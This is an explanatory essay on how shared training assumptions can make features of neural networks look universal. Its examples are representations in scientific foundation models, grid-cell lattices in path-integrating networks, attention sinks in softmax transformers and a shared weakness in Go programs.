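*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built to represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of text, and others receive the positions of its atoms. Many of the models that receive positions predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms. On a collection of materials, the models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more like those of the best model.

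One comparison shows how an effect of training could be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and some architectures have this symmetry built in, but the Orb V3 models don't. One Orb V3 version was instead trained with a penalty that discourages its predictions from changing when the molecule rotates, and its representations closely resembled those of models with the built-in symmetry. The representations of another version, which had almost the same number of weights but no penalty, resembled them much less. The two versions also calculate forces differently, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that networks can develop such representations even when the symmetry isn't built into their architecture.

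The researchers then compared models on two kinds of input. Most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on materials, so a collection of materials was familiar to them and a collection of larger, more complex molecules was not. (The exceptions include UMA, which had trained on both.)

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate models | Similar to one another | Few models are accurate |
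| Inaccurate models | Different from one another | Similar to one another |
| Models group mainly by | Training data | Architecture |

On the materials, two different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than two copies of one architecture trained on different datasets. On the molecules, the pattern reversed. A researcher who tested only the materials could have had good evidence that training data was the main cause of the differences, while one who tested only the molecules could have had good evidence that it was architecture.

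On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models gave similar representations that lacked information needed for accurate predictions, so their high agreement was a sign of a common failure. They agreed mostly about the overall arrangement of the molecules, since they agreed more about nearest neighbours on the familiar materials.

Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the similar representations to limited training data and built-in assumptions. Part of the similarity may have a simpler explanation. A model that can't distinguish the finer details of a molecule may represent mainly obvious properties, such as which elements the molecule contains, and these are the same for every model. Comparing each model's representations with a simple count of the atoms of each element would test this.

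A model's disagreement with the others is also hard to interpret. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations differed from those of the other accurate models. The researchers suggest that it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and point out that an Orb V3 model does much better on a more varied test. But MACE-OFF was trained on molecules, while most of the others were trained on materials, so it may also represent something about small molecules that those models couldn't learn from their data. Training the MACE and Orb architectures on both datasets would separate the two explanations.

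## Finding artefacts that all the compared systems share

If every available model is built on the same assumption, the objection that the models aren't independent applies to all of them, and comparing them can't answer it. The researcher has to list what the models share, then train new networks with one item on the list changed.

### Grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Each one fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice that covers the floor. The cells belong to groups called *modules*. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

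Artificial networks can learn path integration too. They receive a starting position and a series of velocities, and are trained to report the current position. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) reported units in such networks whose activity formed lattices, though these were often square. The same year, Banino and colleagues described grid-like units that "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) obtained regular hexagonal lattices in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*.

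Several teams' networks had apparently arrived at the same code as the brain, so it was natural to see the lattice as the solution to path integration. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) also reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as support for grid coding as an effective representation in general, but it could equally have been a sign that something other than path integration was producing the lattices.

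Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the idea by varying the design. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, using four recurrent architectures, four activation functions and three optimisers. They also varied the *target*, the form in which the network had to report the position:

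- two coordinates, or a distance and an angle
- a set of output units that each prefer one location, with activity that falls off around it in a bell curve (a Gaussian target)
- the same, but with activity that dips below zero in a ring around the preferred location (a difference-of-Gaussians target, which subtracts a wide bell curve from a narrow one)
- a close relative of the last, the difference of softmaxes.

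According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), a news article from Fiete's institute, nearly 90% of the networks learned the task. About 10% of those, or about 1,000 networks, had grid-like units, counting any network in which even one unit passed the threshold.

The 10% doesn't measure how often path integration leads to grids, because Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings that had produced grids before. Which networks had grids matters more. They found no lattices when the training targets were coordinates, angles or Gaussians. They did find lattices with difference-of-softmaxes targets and, very rarely, with difference-of-Gaussians targets that closely resembled them.

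Comparing architectures would not have revealed this, because when Sorscher and colleagues trained three very different architectures on the same targets, the results agreed every time.

| Target | Constraint | Result in all three architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bell curves | None | Square lattices |
| Bell curves with a surrounding dip | None | Irregular, roughly periodic patterns |
| Bell curves with a surrounding dip | No negative activity (or, in one architecture, no negative weights) | Hexagonal lattices |

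One of the three was a feedforward network that received no velocity input and did no path integration. It still developed hexagonal lattices, so the lattice can't be evidence that a network is doing path integration.

### How the target produces a lattice

Sorscher and colleagues supplied the explanation themselves. Their theory leaves out movement and asks which pattern of activity would best help a hidden unit to produce the targets. Let P be a table of the target activity, with a row for each location and a column for each output unit. Let g be the hidden unit's activity at each location, with its total squared activity fixed at 1. The unit should minimise

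‖P − ggᵀP‖² + (penalty for negative activity)

The first term is smallest when g matches the pattern that explains most of the variation in the targets. If the output units cover the arena evenly, the candidate patterns are approximately waves, so the best one depends on which spatial frequencies are strongest in the targets.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of the dip. A bell curve of width 1 has strength exp(−*k*²/2) at frequency *k*. Subtracting a bell curve twice as wide and half as high leaves exp(−*k*²/2) − exp(−2*k*²).

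| Frequency *k* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bell curve | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Bell curve with a surrounding dip | 0 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The plain bell curve is strongest at frequency zero, which corresponds to uniform activity. With the dip, the strongest frequency is close to 1, so the hidden units reproduce the targets best with waves of roughly that frequency. In two dimensions the waves can run in any direction, and many combinations of them reproduce the targets equally well.

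The penalty for negative activity then favours a combination of three equal waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart, which produces peaks in a hexagonal lattice. If each wave has an amplitude of 1, the sum reaches 3 where the crests meet but never falls below −1.5, because the troughs never fully coincide. Two such waves crossing at right angles have a sum that ranges from −2 to 2, so their pattern's troughs are twice as deep relative to its peaks.

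This theory also explains why the lattice spacing in Schaeffer and colleagues' networks increased with the width of the target. The programmer chose that width, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. When the researchers made the targets more like real place cells (neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular locations), with several preferred locations per unit and varying widths, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

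The training targets may not explain every published lattice. Cueva and Wei trained their networks to output plain coordinates and still found square lattices, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not obtain square lattices with that target.

### The replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that hexagonal grids emerge reliably where their theory predicts them, and only there. This defends the theory but also supports their critics' main point, because the theory is about the targets. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) made this argument in their answer, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

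The critics also argued that grids do not appear reliably even where the theory predicts them. Among 1,086 runs with difference-of-Gaussians targets inside the predicted range, only one produced lattices as good as those from the difference of softmaxes, and two further runs with the same settings but different seeds did not. Sorscher and colleagues had shown stable grids for target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. The critics varied the width from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids appeared and disappeared, even after they enlarged their networks to match.

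Another disagreement was about plain Gaussian targets. Sorscher's team released code that produced square lattices with these targets, but it used a more complicated architecture with heavy *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared, though the networks tracked their position as well as before.

The papers that reported hexagonal grids described the training target as a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used the difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the target as described did not develop grids. A list of shared assumptions compiled only from the published methods would therefore have missed the assumption that mattered most.

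### What path integration does explain

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of this work and argues that path integration matters because it gives the grid cells in a module a shared orientation. Models without path integration can produce hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees. Adding it gives all the lattices the same orientation, as in a real module, which makes it easy to update the cells' activity as the animal moves. If the cells are shifted copies of one another, knowing which cell is active and that the animal has stepped north is enough to determine which cell should be active next, wherever the animal is.

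Having several modules depends on another assumption, that the objective is nonlinear. A linear objective keeps rewarding a code for separating locations that are already easy to tell apart, whereas a nonlinear one gives more reward for separating locations that are still hard to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best code for each combination, with few neurons and no negative activity.

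| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregularly placed fields | Several grid modules |

Place cells were best in all four cases when there were more neurons than locations to distinguish. The researchers conclude that grid modules result from path integration combined with a nonlinear position code and biological constraints such as non-negative activity. This claim is much better supported than the original one, that path integration alone leads to grids.

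Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several grid-cell modules emerge as the best solution, one from Dorrell's own group and one from Schaeffer's. Both use the nonlinear objective that Dorrell's group proposed, so their agreement could reflect a shared assumption. Both also let each movement select its own set of weights, so neither includes the cells that the brain seems to use to update position. In standard recurrent networks trained on the task, units with striped patterns do the updating, and the networks can do the task without their grid units.

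Reviewers for the journal *eLife* also objected that Dorrell and Whittington's review overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, and the two agreed to moderate the claim. They did not accept that producing grid cells only in a narrow range of settings refutes a model, since the brain could use those settings. That is a reasonable defence of a model of the brain, but it doesn't support the claim that the task alone requires grid cells, because most settings that solve the task don't produce them.

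### Attention sinks

Most language models are built so that their attention weights add up to 1. At each position in a text, an attention head scores the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights, and adds up information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. The weights usually come from *softmax*, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In many models, a large share of the weight goes to the first token, regardless of what it is. Researchers call this an *attention sink*.

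Attention sinks occur in small and large models, in models that encode word order in different ways, and in models that process images, so they would count as universal by the standards of most comparisons. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, argues that they result from softmax. A head often has nothing to contribute, but softmax doesn't let it give every token a weight of zero. Instead, it can put nearly all the weight on a token that carries almost no information. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

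Ran-Milo proves this for a simple task in which the network must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, at one marked position and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax network put some attention weight on ordinary tokens at the unmarked positions, it would have to shrink their contribution to almost nothing to output zero whatever they contained. But then it couldn't output their average at the marked position. So at the unmarked positions, it must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

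Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which doesn't force the weights to add up to a fixed total, and the sink disappeared. The trained networks did the task as accurately as before, with almost no attention on the first token. He concludes that normalisation, rather than the structure of the task, is the fundamental cause. But his proof depends on both, since a head that never had to output zero wouldn't require a sink.

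These were tiny networks, but experiments on language models support the same conclusion. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) added a *gate*, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1, to the output of attention. It eliminated sinks in a model with 1 billion parameters and in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% when each head had its own, but only to 30.1% when the heads shared one. With a shared gate, the model can't switch off one head without switching off the others.

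*Softpick* (2025) compares several replacements for standard attention. The paper's sink rate metric is roughly the percentage of heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a threshold.

| Attention | Sink rate, threshold 0.2 | Sink rate, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.0% | 34.9% |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 24.4% | 16.4% |
| Softmax with a learned extra term in the denominator | 19.3% | 8.8% |
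| ReLU variant | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated attention | 5.0% | 2.0% |

The second and third variants let the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1, yet many sinks remain. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* therefore overstates its conclusion that any change that lets a head attend less removes the sink. It also notes that the evidence on gating covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

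Even where the sink vanishes, its function may not. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that an ordinary sink already works as a gate. If a head puts 90% of its weight on a first token that contributes almost nothing, its output is about a tenth of what it would have been had it ignored that token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves an exact version for softmax with a learned extra term. If Z is the sum of the exponentials of the real tokens' scores and *b* is the learned value, each token's weight is

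exp(score)/(Z + exp(*b*)) = exp(score)/Z × Z/(Z + exp(*b*))

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight, and the second is a gate that is the same for every token. The concentration of attention on the first token is thus largely an artefact of softmax, but the ability to switch a head off recurs in a different form. Researchers who compared attention patterns would conclude that the feature had gone, but they might not if they compared what the heads contribute.

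### A weakness that survived a change of architecture

Some shared features remain when the suspected assumption changes. Go programs that easily beat the best human players can misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports this weakness in KataGo and in programs that other teams had trained separately, including Leela Zero.

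All these programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Recognising a loop requires information from distant parts of the board, so convolution was a plausible cause of the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in a program built on a vision transformer, which can relate any two points directly.

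The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution. The task isn't the obvious explanation either, since misjudging a group can't help a program win. But the programs shared other features, such as training on self-play games, where loops of this kind may be rare. The comparison also concerned behaviour, so the two architectures could make the same mistake for different internal reasons.

### Choosing what to change

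A list of shared assumptions should cover the output targets, the objective, constraints on activity, normalisation, the optimiser, the training data and the analysis tools. The tools are a sensible place to start, because changing them requires no retraining. After that, the best candidate to test is an assumption that is enough to derive the feature without mentioning the task. The difference-of-Gaussians target would have been the top candidate, since its preferred frequency determines the lattice spacing.

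The researcher can also do the reverse, keeping the assumption and removing the task, as with the feedforward network for grid cells. If the feature still appears, the task isn't needed to produce it. Both tests identify a particular cause, unlike Qian and Pehlevan's penalty for similarity, which pushes networks toward any other solution.

After each change, the researcher has to check that the networks still perform the task to the same standard.

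| Result of retraining without the assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The task succeeds and the feature is gone | The task does not require the feature |
| The task succeeds and the feature remains | The feature does not depend on this assumption, but may depend on another |
| The task succeeds and something else does the same job | The function may be universal, but this way of carrying it out is not |
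| The task fails | Inconclusive, because the networks may have learned too little to need the feature |

A few runs are enough to detect an all-or-nothing effect. Suppose four networks with the assumption all have the feature and four without it all lack it. If the assumption made no difference, the probability of a split this clean in either direction would be 2/70, or about 3%. With three networks of each kind, it would be 2/20, or 10%. Five of each would be a sensible minimum, since one run may fail for unrelated reasons. Partial effects need many more runs. A researcher would need about 25 networks of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 40% in the share that have the feature. A single retraining can be badly misleading, as when one run produced grids and two others of the same design did not.

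Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, but a smaller model can stand in for it if it has the same feature. Sometimes published models already provide the contrast. Ran-Milo points out, for instance, that sinks don't appear in models based on Mamba, although those models differ from transformers in much more than softmax. Researchers can also change the assumption in a copy of the trained model and continue training. If the feature disappears and performance recovers, this suggests that the feature depended on the assumption. If the feature remains, it may only be left over from the original training.

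When none of this is possible, the researcher should state the shared assumption as part of the claim. For example, later experiments can't overturn the finding that every softmax transformer examined has attention sinks, but the broader claim that language models need attention sinks would have been wrong.
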